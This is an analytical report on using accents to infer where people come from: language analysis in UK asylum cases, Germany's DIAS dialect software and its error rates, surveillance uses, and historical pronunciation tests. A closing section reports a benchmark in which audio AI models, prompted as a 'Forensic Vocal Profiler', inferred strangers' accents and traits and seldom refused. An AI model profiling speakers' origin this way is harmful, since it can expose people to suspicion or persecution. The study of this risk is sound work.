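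The test also doesn't settle whether native speakers or linguists should do the analysis. Muhammad-Gombe, French and Chodroff point out that none of the linguists was a native speaker of Ghanaian English, so nobody in the test had both kinds of knowledge. In a 2015 study by Hedegard, cited by Foulkes and colleagues, the linguists did specialise in the language, and native speakers still did at least as well. But seven voices are very few, and with only two Nigerians, one unusual speaker could change the result considerably.

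The best argument for teams is that the Ghanaians and the academics struggled with different recordings. On one, 44% of the Ghanaians were wrong but only 10% of the academics, while on another, 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics were wrong. The two groups were apparently listening for different things, so each might have caught some of the other's errors.

### The Supreme Court on Sprakab's certainty

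The UK Supreme Court considered two of Sprakab's reports in *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014). MN and KY had each claimed asylum as members of a minority clan from Mogadishu, in Somalia. Sprakab concluded that both spoke like people from Kenya, and the Home Office refused their claims.

The report on KY was based on an 18-minute telephone call. According to the report, her Somali was "with certainty not" from Somalia and "with certainty" from Kenya. "With certainty" was the strongest of Sprakab's four grades. Analysts EA20 and EA17 and Linguist 04, identified only by these codes, added that her knowledge of her home area "sounds rehearsed for the occasion". EA20's summary listed a law degree from Somalia, work as an interpreter, 476 earlier analyses and a last visit to Somalia in 1990. KY gave her year of birth as 1988, so EA20 had not heard speech in Somalia itself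 since KY was about two.

In an earlier case, RB, the Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, had examined Sprakab's methods and approved them. It advised judges that where a clear and reasoned analysis gave a certain or nearly certain result, "little more will be required" to decide whether an applicant's history was true. The judge who heard MN's and KY's appeals treated this guidance as nearly decisive and dismissed both.

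The Supreme Court unanimously found this approach wrong, but Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, held that tribunals could still admit Sprakab's reports. He held that the findings in RB showed acceptable expertise and method, unless the evidence in a particular case pointed the other way. But a tribunal must weigh a report by its reasoning and its authors' expertise, not by how certain they sound, and must consider it together with all the other evidence. He also wanted analysts to explain how they knew where people use a particular dialect or feature, which Sprakab's reports often did not do.

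The court also had to decide whether the analysts could stay anonymous. A person is normally entitled to know who is giving evidence against them, but Sprakab reported that disappointed applicants had threatened its analysts. The court accepted that a tribunal may allow the company to withhold names, because several people had worked on each report, their qualifications were disclosed and the tribunal could obtain the names if necessary. It refused to make this a general rule, so each tribunal must be satisfied that the risk justifies anonymity and that the applicant can still challenge the evidence. Lord Carnwath suggested requiring analysts to disclose any occasion on which a court had rejected their conclusions, and considered it essential that an applicant's own expert get the recording.

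The Home Office lost both cases. It had already conceded that Sprakab's analysts had shown no expertise in judging what the two applicants knew about Somalia. The court thought the remark about rehearsed answers was suitable for an advocate to make, but not an expert witness. The first judges had relied on those comments along with the linguistic findings. KY won her appeal, and MN's case went back to the Upper Tribunal. The court did not decide whether Sprakab had been right about their speech.

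### When the Home Office allows an analysis

The current British guidance is version 29, dated 21 August 2026. That update changed only the request form, according to the change log on UK Visas and Immigration's web page *Language analysis* (first published in 2013). A more important change came in October 2025, when the Home Office stopped requiring the applicant's consent.

An officer needs a specific reason to suspect that someone has given a false origin before requesting a test. Examples include an accent that seems wrong for the claimed region, contradictory statements, unreliable documents and being unable to name landmarks near home. A senior caseworker must approve the test by email. Officers may not test children under 12, or anyone whose claimed origin they already have enough evidence to accept. A test should not normally be necessary if evidence such as a fingerprint match or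 a visa application clearly shows another nationality.

The booking form has space for circumstances that might have influenced the applicant's speech. An officer could note there that Karim spent 12 years in Cairo, so the analyst would know to expect Egyptian features.

Officials must not base a decision on the report alone. They have to consider all the evidence and weigh the report by its conclusion and reasoning, in line with the Supreme Court's approach. They may put the preliminary opinion to the applicant and ask for an explanation, but the decision must not mention that opinion. Nobody can legally be forced to take part, though officials may count an unexplained refusal against the applicant alongside other evidence.

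The ban on relying on the report alone gives less protection than it seems to, because an officer who ordered a test over an odd accent could cite both that impression and the report, counting the accent twice. The guidance also describes the results as mainly helping to establish "nationality origin", although Sprakab's manager had agreed in RB that linguistic analysis cannot determine nationality.

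### People compared with software

An analyst can notice a mixture of speech features that no single accent label describes. In 2005 British police arrested a man who was travelling on a dead child's identity and called himself Lord Buckingham. He refused to say who he was, and people speculated that he was Australian, South African or an Eastern European spy. Foulkes and colleagues analysed his police interview for a television company. Most of his speech was standard south-eastern English, but he sometimes pronounced the r in words like "car", said "news" without a y sound, and gave "Buckingham" a full "ham" at the end. The analysts ruled out all three theories and thought he was most likely from the United States. A few days later a woman in Florida recognised her brother, Charles Stopford, from a photograph.

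A classifier with a list of English accents might well have labelled the speaker south-eastern English, since most of his speech fit that description. Doing better took a large team of experienced linguists, who still found it very hard to agree even though they were working on some of the best-documented varieties in the world. A Canadian colleague leaned towards a British dialect.

Analysts can also ask the speaker questions. If Karim says *dilwa'ti* for "now", an interviewer can ask where he went to school. The interviewer can also change the subject to prompt words with a vowel he hasn't used yet. A tribunal can question an analyst about the reasons for a conclusion, which it cannot do with a neural network's score.

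Human analysts cost more and take longer than software. In 2012 the Home Office paid £350 for each analysis, and used them in about 5% of asylum cases. It paid another £350 for a written translation of the interview if the case went to appeal. Analysts' judgements also vary from one listener to the next, whereas a program normally gives the same recording the same score every time. Vallorani (2026) reports in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* that German officials have acknowledged a 15% margin of error for their dialect software. The British guidance gives no error rate for the analysts.

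Measuring one would be slow but feasible. A test with 200 speakers of known origin would take one analyst roughly one to two years, at one or two days per recording. Sprakab alone was completing about 4,000 analyses a year at the time of RB, so the test would have added about 5% to that year's work.

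## Germany's dialect software for asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) commissioned 702 analyses of asylum seekers' speech from human experts in 2016. In 2021 it ran its dialect software, DIAS (*Dialektidentifizierungsassistent*), 15,052 times. In June 2026 Germany was still the only country actively using such a tool in asylum cases, according to Juliane Beck's article for Verfassungsblog. Most of the public figures come from the federal government's written answers to questions from the Left party in parliament.

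### The promise of 2017

Well over a million people applied for asylum in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and BAMF took far longer than its three-month target to decide cases. The broadcaster DW reported in *Germany to test speech recognition tech on refugees* (2017) that about 60% of asylum seekers arrived without identity papers. Two scandals added to the pressure. In December 2016, Anis Amri, a Tunisian who had used several identities, drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market. A few months later, it emerged that Franco A., a far-right German soldier, had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian refugee.

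BAMF presented the software in Bamberg in July 2017. Frank-Jürgen Weise, the government's commissioner for refugee management, said that with the software "we would not have had Franco A.", according to DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* (2017). He said BAMF would have recognised that people in Damascus don't speak that sort of French. Franco A. had spoken French and no Arabic, and Frank Herrmann of the Pirate Party objected at the time that interviewers needed no software to notice that something was odd. Herrmann added that the authorities had rejected Amri's asylum claim before the attack.

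Manzotti writes in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that BAMF introduced DIAS and two other identification tools under the pressure of the Franco A. scandal. The scandal may have sped up the rollout, but the project is older. The German government's first answer on the subject, *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017), states that Weise had decided on the software in the first quarter of 2017. BAMF placed the order on 12 April, two weeks before police arrested Franco A. It held no tender because it used an existing framework contract. The order was for software to recognise a person's country of origin from their language, although no dialect can reveal that.

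### From the phone call to the hearing

Applicants usually encounter DIAS on the day they file their claim. Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who came to Germany in 2019, told Mrkaja that staff led him into a room full of screens that felt to him like a "cybersecurity room" (*KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, 2025).

BAMF uses DIAS on people aged 14 or over who say they speak one of the languages covered and who either have no valid passport or equivalent or have papers that BAMF doubts. A missing passport is therefore enough for German officials, whereas British officials need a specific reason to suspect a false origin. The legal basis is section 16 of the Asylum Act, which lets BAMF record applicants' speech outside the formal hearing to determine their country or region of origin, provided it tells them beforehand.

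BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) shows that the official first enters the applicant's file and personal numbers, then dials an internal number. The applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. Human experts work from about 30 minutes of recording. The government defended the shorter recording by saying that only the applicant speaks in it, whereas the longer ones also include the official and the interpreter.

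With no interpreter present, the applicant also can't drift towards an interpreter's dialect. But nobody asks questions that might bring out a word or vowel that reveals where the applicant grew up. Some Arabic speakers may also switch to Standard Arabic, which is not among the dialects DIAS reports.

DIAS then produces a PDF with percentages, the length of the recording and the amount of speech in it. Beck gives the example of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi, the Arabic of north-west Africa. This result would support a man's claim to be from Kuwait and count against a claim to be from Damascus. If the software finds a better match outside its list, the report gives "other language" or "other dialect", according to the German government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

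The report goes into the applicant's file before the hearing. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the interviewer must raise the conflict and let the applicant respond. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases commission a human expert, who works from a new recording, but a mismatch does not trigger this automatically. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, BAMF (2022) stated that linguists and native speakers do not recheck the software's results.

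Staff have not always followed BAMF's rules, which required at least two minutes of speech. Members of parliament obtained a report based on only 25.7 seconds. In its reply of April 2018, *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government (Bundesregierung) said it did not have that report and knew of no breaches. But it listed too little speech and the small number of stored speech samples as the two known sources of error.

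### The software and its recordings

BAMF developed DIAS with the IT company Atos, according to FIfF, an association of German computer professionals. Its engine is Nuance Speech Suite, a commercial product that BAMF licenses. It compares each recording with language models, which are statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect sound.

Beck quotes a list of the software's techniques: i-vectors, statistics on how often each speech sound occurs, and analysis of syntax. Most researchers have since moved from i-vectors to neural networks. In 2017 the government said the software did not rely on machine learning. That is hard to reconcile with the use of i-vectors, which depend on patterns learned from recordings, and with the government's later report of "training" the models.

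It gave the number of training recordings in August 2022, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*:

| Language or dialect | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Farsi | 1,759 |
| Dari | 614 |

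Half of the Arabic recordings are in Levantine. The table does not show how many people spoke in them or for how long. The manufacturer also supplied models of 19 other languages, including Turkish, German and Tamil, to help the software recognise speech outside its main list. Kurdish is not among them, although BAMF was considering a Kurdish model in 2017 and still planning one in 2022.

In December 2018 the German government classified the number of recordings per dialect as secret, arguing in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) that the figures could help people prepare a deception. It published the figures less than four years later.

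Most of the recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Clickworker, a company that pays people for small online tasks, supplied some, and BAMF added anonymised Arabic samples of its own. The consortium's recordings may be flawed, because Bořil, Sangwan and Hansen could identify dialects from the silences in its Arabic telephone conversations. The only consortium collection that BAMF is publicly known to use is a Levantine package it bought in 2017 for €3,721.62, so outsiders can't tell whether DIAS learned to recognise telephone lines along with dialects. Vallorani objects that they also can't check how well the samples represent remote areas and minorities.

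DIAS began with Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and BAMF later added Maghrebi. Dari, Farsi and Pashto followed in July 2022. BAMF stopped using the software on Pashto speakers in April 2023, though the Pashto model remains active. The official explanation is that BAMF had so many Afghan applicants that it dropped the test to speed up their cases. Members of parliament quote this explanation in their questions to the government, printed with the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), and find it surprising because the tool was supposed to make officials' work easier.

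### The official recognition rates

The government has published several recognition rates for DIAS:

| Date of statement | What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Arabic | about 80% |
| December 2018 | Arabic | about 85% |
| December 2018 | Levantine Arabic alone | over 90% |
| August 2022 | Arabic, 2017 to 2020 | about 80% |
| August 2022 | Arabic, after training in 2021 | about 85% |
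| August 2022 | Dari and Farsi | 73.07% |
| August 2022 | Pashto | 77.7% |
| November 2023 | Arabic, after training in 2023 | about 87% |
| June 2026, as Beck reports it | Dialects | up to 85% |

The figures contradict one another. In 2018 the government gave the current rate as 85%, but in 2022 it put the 2018 rate at about 80%. "Up to 85%" is lower than the 2023 figure of 87%, and could apply only to the dialect with the highest rate.

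The government has said little about how the software was tested. In 2018 the test set consisted of several hundred Arabic samples that language experts had validated and that were not part of the model. Even if each of 300 samples came from a different person, an 85% result would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The rise from 85% to 87% could therefore be due to chance.

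It is also unclear whether the test used BAMF's own phone lines, whether any of the test speakers were also in the training data, and how well DIAS did on each of the other dialects. If the experts validated the samples by ear, the test does not measure how well DIAS identifies where people grew up. The published rates do not separate people who have moved from those who have not.

The 77.7% rate for Pashto is surprisingly low for a separate language, especially as DIAS had more training recordings for it than for anything except Levantine Arabic. This suggests that either the model is weak or the test recordings were difficult. If the recordings were difficult, the Arabic rates might also be lower on similar ones.

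In 2017 the government told parliament that the software's "error rate" was about 20%. In 2022 and 2023 it replied that no error rate existed in the sense of the question, because DIAS only provides an indication of origin. But an indication can still be wrong, and the officials who receive it need to know how often it is.

### How often BAMF uses DIAS, and with what result

BAMF had used the software 9,883 times by early April 2018, and FIfF counts 18,500 uses in the first two years. Use then grew quickly:

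| Period | Uses | Reports that did not support the applicant's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |

Nearly three-quarters of the uses in 2022 came in the second half of the year, after BAMF added the three languages of Iran and Afghanistan.

The percentages in the last column are less reliable than they look because many of the underlying entries are missing. Officials record by hand, usually after the hearing, whether a report supported the applicant. By November 2018 they had done so for only 2,333 of 6,285 reports, and had marked 427 of those (18%) as not supporting the applicant.

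Results differed widely between offices. In Heidelberg, officials recorded that only 2 of 354 reports failed to support the applicant, while in Eisenhüttenstadt the figure was 61 of 112. Applicants' origins explain part of the difference. Half of the people tested in Eisenhüttenstadt said they came from Sudan or Chad, and DIAS has no label for either country's Arabic. But the Heidelberg figure is implausibly low. With a recognition rate of 85%, the software should have assigned the wrong dialect to about 50 of the 354 people even if everyone had told the truth. Officials there may have marked a report as supportive once the applicant had explained the discrepancy, or may have paid little attention to the results.

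The share of reports that did not support applicants also varied by nationality:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | January to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | fewer than ten cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

The jump from 8.7% to 72.2% for Yemenis probably has more to do with small case numbers or inconsistent labelling than with a sudden wave of people falsely claiming to be Yemeni. The 72.2% matches 13 cases out of 18, and Sudan's 70.6% matches 12 out of 17. Both percentages may therefore rest on fewer than 20 people, though the true totals could be multiples of these, since the government published no case numbers. Officials also have to decide for themselves which of the five Arabic labels fits a Yemeni or a Sudanese, and they may not all choose the same one.

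The Syrian figures matter most because Syrians account for about half of all uses. If DIAS recognises 90% of Levantine speakers, as the government claimed in 2018, a mismatch rate of 29.3% in the reports on Syrians means that at least a fifth of the people tested spoke something other than Levantine Arabic. Some could be impostors, but others could be truthful speakers of Mesopotamian Arabic from north-eastern Syria, or people who left the country as children, like the invented Karim.

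The software would normally give a Moroccan who claimed to be Algerian the same Maghrebi label as a real Algerian, so Algeria's low figure doesn't prove that applicants were honest either.

None of these figures show what happened to the applicants. In 2018 the government said it did not know how many negative dialect results had led to negative decisions. In 2023 it said it kept no count of the cases in which BAMF then commissioned a human expert. Those cases would allow a direct comparison between DIAS and experts on real applicants.

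### The evaluation

In December 2017 the government planned to launch the software nationwide on 1 April 2018, without waiting for the results of its own evaluation of the pilot, which it expected in the second quarter. It also planned for researchers to study the software in 2018, but by December of that year none were involved. In August 2022 it was still preparing to bring in a German university.

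TH Nürnberg, a technical university in the city where BAMF is based, evaluated DIAS in 2024. In June 2026 Beck reported that the white paper with the results was still unpublished and had no publication date. By then BAMF had been using the software for almost nine years. Beck also learned that linguists had last properly checked the quality of the training data in 2023.

### BAMF's case for the software

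BAMF's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, describe DIAS as an early, supplementary and optional check of origin that should make asylum decisions more reliable. The government argued in 2018 that dialect is often the only clue to where applicants come from, apart from their own statements. It called the software an independent, objective and scalable way to check a claimed origin. An interviewer who knows the result beforehand can ask better questions, and one hearing may be enough. BAMF also expected the technology to expose false identities.

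The government insists that people make the decisions. In November 2026 it repeated that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account, and that interviewers use them to ask specific questions. It gives an expert's report more weight than the software's result.

This argument has some merit. About four in five reports support the applicant, which may help a truthful person who has lost every document. If the software classifies an applicant's dialect as Egyptian, an interviewer who asks where they went to school may learn that they spent 12 years in Cairo and quickly resolve the discrepancy.

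The government also claims that the software has often saved it from commissioning much more expensive expert reports. DIAS cost about €3.8 million from 2017 to 2021. In 2021 it cost €831,060, or about €55 per use, surely far less than an expert would charge. But BAMF would never have commissioned an expert report for most of the people tested. It commissioned only 702 in 2016, and could have bought that many at nearly €1,200 each with the money it spent on DIAS in 2021. Unless a report costs more than that, savings on expert reports alone cannot cover the software's cost.

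### The objections

Mark Liberman, the consortium's director, told AlgorithmWatch that there is no well-defined boundary between language and dialect, which was one reason he thought separating Farsi, Dari and Pashto was "pretty much hopeless". A rate of 73% for Dari and Farsi is better than guessing, but it means that more than a quarter of the test recordings got a wrong answer.

Linguists also object that people's speech changes over their lives, particularly if they spend years in other countries. Asked about this in 2018, the government replied that the software focuses on phonetics, so a speaker's acquired language skills are irrelevant. But pronunciation changes too, as it did for the Canadians in Alabama. Herrmann had raised a similar problem in 2017 with the example of a Jordanian who marries, lives in Syria for 20 years and then has to flee the war. He said the software might correctly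 detect a Jordanian dialect, but that would be of little value.

Clara Bünger, the Left party member behind several of the parliamentary questions, doubts that DIAS can give valid indications of identity and origin. She accuses BAMF of a "culture of distrust" and wants it to train its staff better instead of buying "fallible and expensive technical solutions".

Manzotti, a legal scholar, objects that DIAS gives its result before applicants can tell their story, and she finds it hard to believe that this does not prejudice the interviewer. She also sees a double standard, because BAMF runs DIAS whenever it cannot establish an applicant's nationality beyond doubt, but accepts a much less certain result from it.

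It is unclear how much officials rely on DIAS. AlgorithmWatch reports that it has strongly influenced some people's cases, but the Heidelberg figures suggest that some offices rarely hold a result against anyone. Beck found that BAMF could not say exactly how much weight the reports carry in decisions. In June 2026 she knew of no pending court cases about DIAS, so judges had not settled the question either.

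The results can still mislead officials even though the government calls them mere hints, because a hint is useful only if it changes how much an official believes the applicant. If false claims are rare, most applicants whose result doesn't match their stated origin may be telling the truth, and an interviewer who doesn't know this may give the result far too much weight.

Training could help interviewers and decision-makers, but BAMF's 2018 course was for the office staff who make the recordings. The one-day course covered DIAS and three other tools in about four hours. When members of parliament asked how many interviewers and decision-makers had attended, the government answered that using the tools was the office staff's job. New decision-makers saw the training slides, which included help with reading the reports. Beck reports that BAMF still does not properly train its staff in how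 DIAS works, what its limits are, or how to avoid trusting a machine's output too readily.

### The European pilot

In 2020 BAMF proposed to other European migration agencies a pilot project that would make DIAS part of a common language test for asylum seekers. By August 2022 Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were taking part in the discussions. BAMF demonstrated the software in Norway and Switzerland.

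The project was more modest than the proposal. Its main purpose was to find out whether countries could exchange speech samples, and what legal, technical and organisational problems that would raise. BAMF sent anonymised recordings to the Netherlands for linguists to examine. It ran DIAS only on its own premises and did not give the software to any other country. The government said the pilot was not meant to collect training data.

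No other country had adopted DIAS by June 2026, but in 2023 the European Union's asylum agency announced a common platform for language assessment, with an AI tool as the first step and a pool of human analysts as the second. Manzotti says that the German experience inspired the plan and expects the tool to be based largely on DIAS. The agency allowed ten years for the project and planned to work on common standards before the software.

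Manzotti expects border authorities to use such a tool during the screening that the EU's new asylum rules require before entry. Authorities must finish screening at the border within seven days, and the nationality they record can determine whether someone gets a full asylum procedure or a faster one with fewer safeguards. Applicants can have an objection noted on the form, but the screening rules give them no way to challenge the recorded nationality.

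## Use in surveillance and by general-purpose AI models

Asylum seekers whom Germany tests with its dialect software know that an official is recording them, and they can respond to the result at a hearing. People whose phone calls or online videos an agency screens in secret don't know about the screening and can't respond to the result. If software labels Karim, the invented man who left Aleppo for Cairo at seven, as Egyptian, nobody asks him where he went to school, and he can't hire an expert to challenge a label he doesn't know exists. If the agency only listens, it never hears his explanation and may never find out how often its software is wrong.

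Software makes it easy for an agency to screen very large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to it. Suppose an agency screens a million callers to find 100 people from one district, using software that recognises 95% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 95 of the people the agency wanted and about 10,000 others.

Covert recordings give the listener an advantage because people talking to their families don't adjust their speech for an official or an interpreter. An agency can also store calls and run them through a new classifier years later, perhaps one with a label for a group nobody was looking for at the time.

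### Three separate harms

Most testing tries to measure misclassification, which can harm the speaker. If software labels a truthful traveller from eastern Syria as Iraqi, that person might face extra questioning at a border or be put on a watch list. As in asylum cases, people from border areas and people who have moved are most at risk.

A correct classification can harm a speaker more than a wrong one. In Bahrain, where Sunni Arabs and the Shia Baharna have distinct dialects, a security service could use an accurate classifier to pick out calls by members of one community without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. Because better software increases this danger, a vendor's test results, however good, are not enough to decide whether such a use is acceptable.

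People may also change how they speak for fear of being heard. They might avoid their dialect on the phone, switch to the standard language or stop calling certain relatives. Parents who hide their dialect even at home may not pass it on to their children. All this can happen even if the software doesn't work or doesn't exist, as long as people believe in it. Direct evidence about accents is thin. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013. That study concerned reading, and avoiding a web page is much easier than changing one's accent.

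### Pronunciation tests used to pick out victims

People used pronunciation to choose whom to kill long before software existed. The word "shibboleth" comes from the biblical Book of Judges, in which the men of Gilead guard the crossings of the Jordan and tell each fugitive to say it. They kill anyone who says "sibboleth", which is how their enemies from Ephraim pronounce the word.

The best-known modern case is the massacre of Haitians that the dictator Rafael Trujillo ordered in the Dominican Republic in October 1937. According to the usual story, soldiers held up a sprig of parsley, asked people what it was, and killed anyone who pronounced the Spanish word, *perejil*, like a speaker of Haitian Creole.

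Historians doubt that this test played much of a part. Lauren Derby and Richard Turits collected testimony from survivors, and Derby's research suggests that the parsley story comes more from legend than from personal accounts. Many victims had been born on the Dominican side of the border and spoke Spanish well enough to pass. When soldiers did use the test, it may have been a pretext for killing people they had already identified as Haitian. Estimates of the number killed range from several thousand to more than 20,000.

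The evidence is firmer for Japan after the Great Kantō earthquake of September 1923. Rumours spread that Koreans were poisoning wells, and vigilantes at roadblocks told passers-by to say *jūgo-en gojissen*, "15 yen 50 sen", which Korean speakers tended to begin with a sound closer to "ch". Mobs, soldiers and police killed Koreans, probably thousands of them. In the village of Fukuda, vigilantes also killed nine Japanese members of a group of travelling pedlars, including children. The pedlars came from Kagawa, hundreds of kilometres to the west, and the villagers mistook their dialect for a foreign accent.

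Software on a telephone network could use accents to sort callers by where they grew up. Unlike at a roadblock, where someone has to stop and question each person, nobody would need to meet the callers, and they would not know they were being tested.

### Police and intelligence agencies

There is much stronger public evidence that agencies use speaker recognition, which identifies individuals, than that they use accent inference. A clear exception is the Speaker Identification Integrated Project, which the European Union funded from 2014 to 2018 and in which Interpol took part. Its public description lists accent, language, sex and age recognition as ways to help find a suspect's voice in intercepted calls and on social media. The accent label narrows the search for one known voice. The description shows that police wanted this component, but not that any force uses it today.

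Human Rights Watch reported in October 2017 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, was helping China's police build a national database of voice samples to recognise particular people in phone conversations. Police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 samples by 2015, and the authorities had required passport applicants in part of Xinjiang to supply one. This is serious evidence of mass voice collection in a region where the state persecutes Uyghurs, but not evidence that police find Uyghurs by their accents.

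Chinese authorities may not need to infer where speakers come from by their accents. iFlytek makes speech recognition for Uyghur and Tibetan, and software can tell Uyghur from Mandarin far more easily than it can detect a Uyghur accent in someone's Mandarin. Accent inference would matter mainly for people who had switched to Mandarin, perhaps to avoid attention.

Documents leaked by Snowden show that the NSA recognised individual speakers and searched transcribed calls for keywords. US agencies have also paid for research into language and dialect. From 2010 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded a programme to extract information from very noisy radio recordings, including which language people were speaking. The target languages were Levantine Arabic, Urdu, Pashto, Farsi and Dari, so the software had to distinguish Iranian Persian from Afghan Persian. Such funding, like IARPA's for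 the accent classifier AccentCL, shows that agencies are interested, but they keep most of the systems they use secret.

### Prison and detention calls

American prisons record most inmates' phone calls. In July 2026 the Texas company LEO Technologies began selling them software that identifies who is speaking on those calls, as Stan (2026) reports in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*. The software's stated purpose is to catch prisoners who call using someone else's identification number. The company promises in its press release that qualified staff will review every finding before anyone acts on it. On its product page, the company also invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for matches, and offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

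In October 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies about a larger system. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* that the system would combine voice biometrics, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees had done. Manríquez (2026) adds in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that ICE wants to build voice profiles from millions of archived calls, including profiles of people outside who pick up the phone. ICE told one possible contractor that it had not yet specified how long it would keep the profiles. ICE made the inquiry through a request for information, which agencies use to find out what vendors can offer, and had not yet bought anything.

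These reports describe both the prison product and the ICE plan as involving speaker recognition, so neither is evidence that anyone infers a caller's origin from an accent. A journalist or auditor checking a particular contract for this kind of inference can look for terms such as "dialect", "language identification" and "speaker attributes", because "voiceprint" and "voice biometrics" normally refer to recognising individuals.

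The two tasks are still connected through the stored data. A voice profile is often an embedding, and in the German study of read and spontaneous speech, even embeddings from a speaker-recognition network carried some information about a speaker's region. Deleting the calls but keeping the profiles would therefore not remove every trace of accent. ICE already has records of its detainees' nationalities, but it may know nothing about the people they call, so an accent label would give it new information about them.

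### Accent questions for general-purpose models

Engineers had to train the systems in earlier sections on thousands of labelled recordings. An audio language model is a general-purpose AI model that takes sound as input and answers questions about it in words. Anyone with an account can upload a stranger's voice message to one and ask where the speaker is from.

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what 13 general-purpose AI models would infer about a speaker from voice alone. The team collected 22,064 clips and asked about eight traits, including age, income, health and accent. Most of the material came from public lectures and the speakers' official biographies. A program extracted the traits from each biography, and the team discarded any that the program had deduced rather than found stated. People then checked the remaining traits against the biographies.

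The prompt told the model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and to ignore what the speaker was saying. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was a refusal. HearSay counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the last column here recalculates accuracy for the accent questions that a model did answer:

| Model | Correct, all questions | Refused | Correct when it answered |
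|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 16% | 47% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, the best open model | 40% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Average of nine models classed as open | 26% | 0.1% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12% | 0.04% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6% | 54% | 14% |

GPT-4o-Audio's low score is only partly due to its refusals, since it was usually wrong when it did answer. Google's most accurate model hardly ever refused. An appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio instead of GPT-4o-Audio, so it is unclear which of the two OpenAI models the team tested.

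The labels in the paper's examples are broad groups: Arabic, Slavic, Romance, Germanic, South Asia, East Asia and English. Most describe the first language that influences a speaker's English, and "Arabic" covers everyone from Rabat to Muscat, so the 54% does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell where half of the speakers grew up. If those seven were the only labels, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time, although the models answered in their own words and did not see a list.

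A judge working with a label as broad as "Arabic" can reward unsupported detail. In one example with that label, the model said the accent was Egyptian because the speaker pronounced "th" as "t", which many Arabic speakers from other countries also do. The judge couldn't use the label to check whether the accent was Egyptian, and someone using the model on a real recording would see only a fluent explanation that names a country.

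The accent clips appear to come from the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection in which everyone reads the same short English passage. The explanations include words from that passage, such as "Stella", "slabs" and "snack". If all the speakers read the same text, their choice of words can't have helped the models. But the archive publishes each speaker's background next to the recording, so some models may have been trained on these clips, which would make the scores too high.

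Recognising a foreign accent in English is much easier than identifying where within a region a speaker grew up. Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly at the harder task in the test on speakers from northern India. An auditor should test the version of the model that an agency uses now.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Wang, Lin and colleagues also told some models to describe the voice and connect its features to the trait before answering. They report that this raised the accent accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash by 22.1 percentage points, to 4.5 times its earlier level, which implies a rise from about 6% to about 28%. The paper's main results also list this model at 28%, so that figure was probably obtained with these instructions. If so, comparing it with models that answered directly is not quite fair.

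With reasoning, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income fell by 13.7 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on weight fell by 23.5 points. The large gain on accent comes from one model, so it is too early to conclude that more reasoning generally makes models better at inferring where a speaker grew up.

The team then added a note to the instructions as a simple defence, telling the model to avoid speculative inferences about sensitive personal traits. Across six models, refusals of questions about income rose from 28% to almost 100%. Refusals of questions about accent rose only from 0.1% to 14%, and three of the six models still refused fewer than 1%. The models apparently treat a person's accent as much less sensitive than their income, although in some countries revealing their accent is more dangerous.

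### What developers allow

OpenAI deliberately drew a similar line for GPT-4o. According to the model's system card, a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI trained it to refuse questions about traits that nobody can determine from audio alone, such as intelligence or religious beliefs, and to give hedged answers about traits that a listener plausibly can, such as accent or nationality. The card's example of an acceptable answer is that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent. By that standard, GPT-4o-Audio refused too often in HearSay, perhaps because the prompt mentioned forensic profiling.

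The policy is reasonable for an accent, which anyone present can hear, but harder to defend for nationality, which an accent alone doesn't establish. A hedge protects the speaker only if the person asking pays attention to it.

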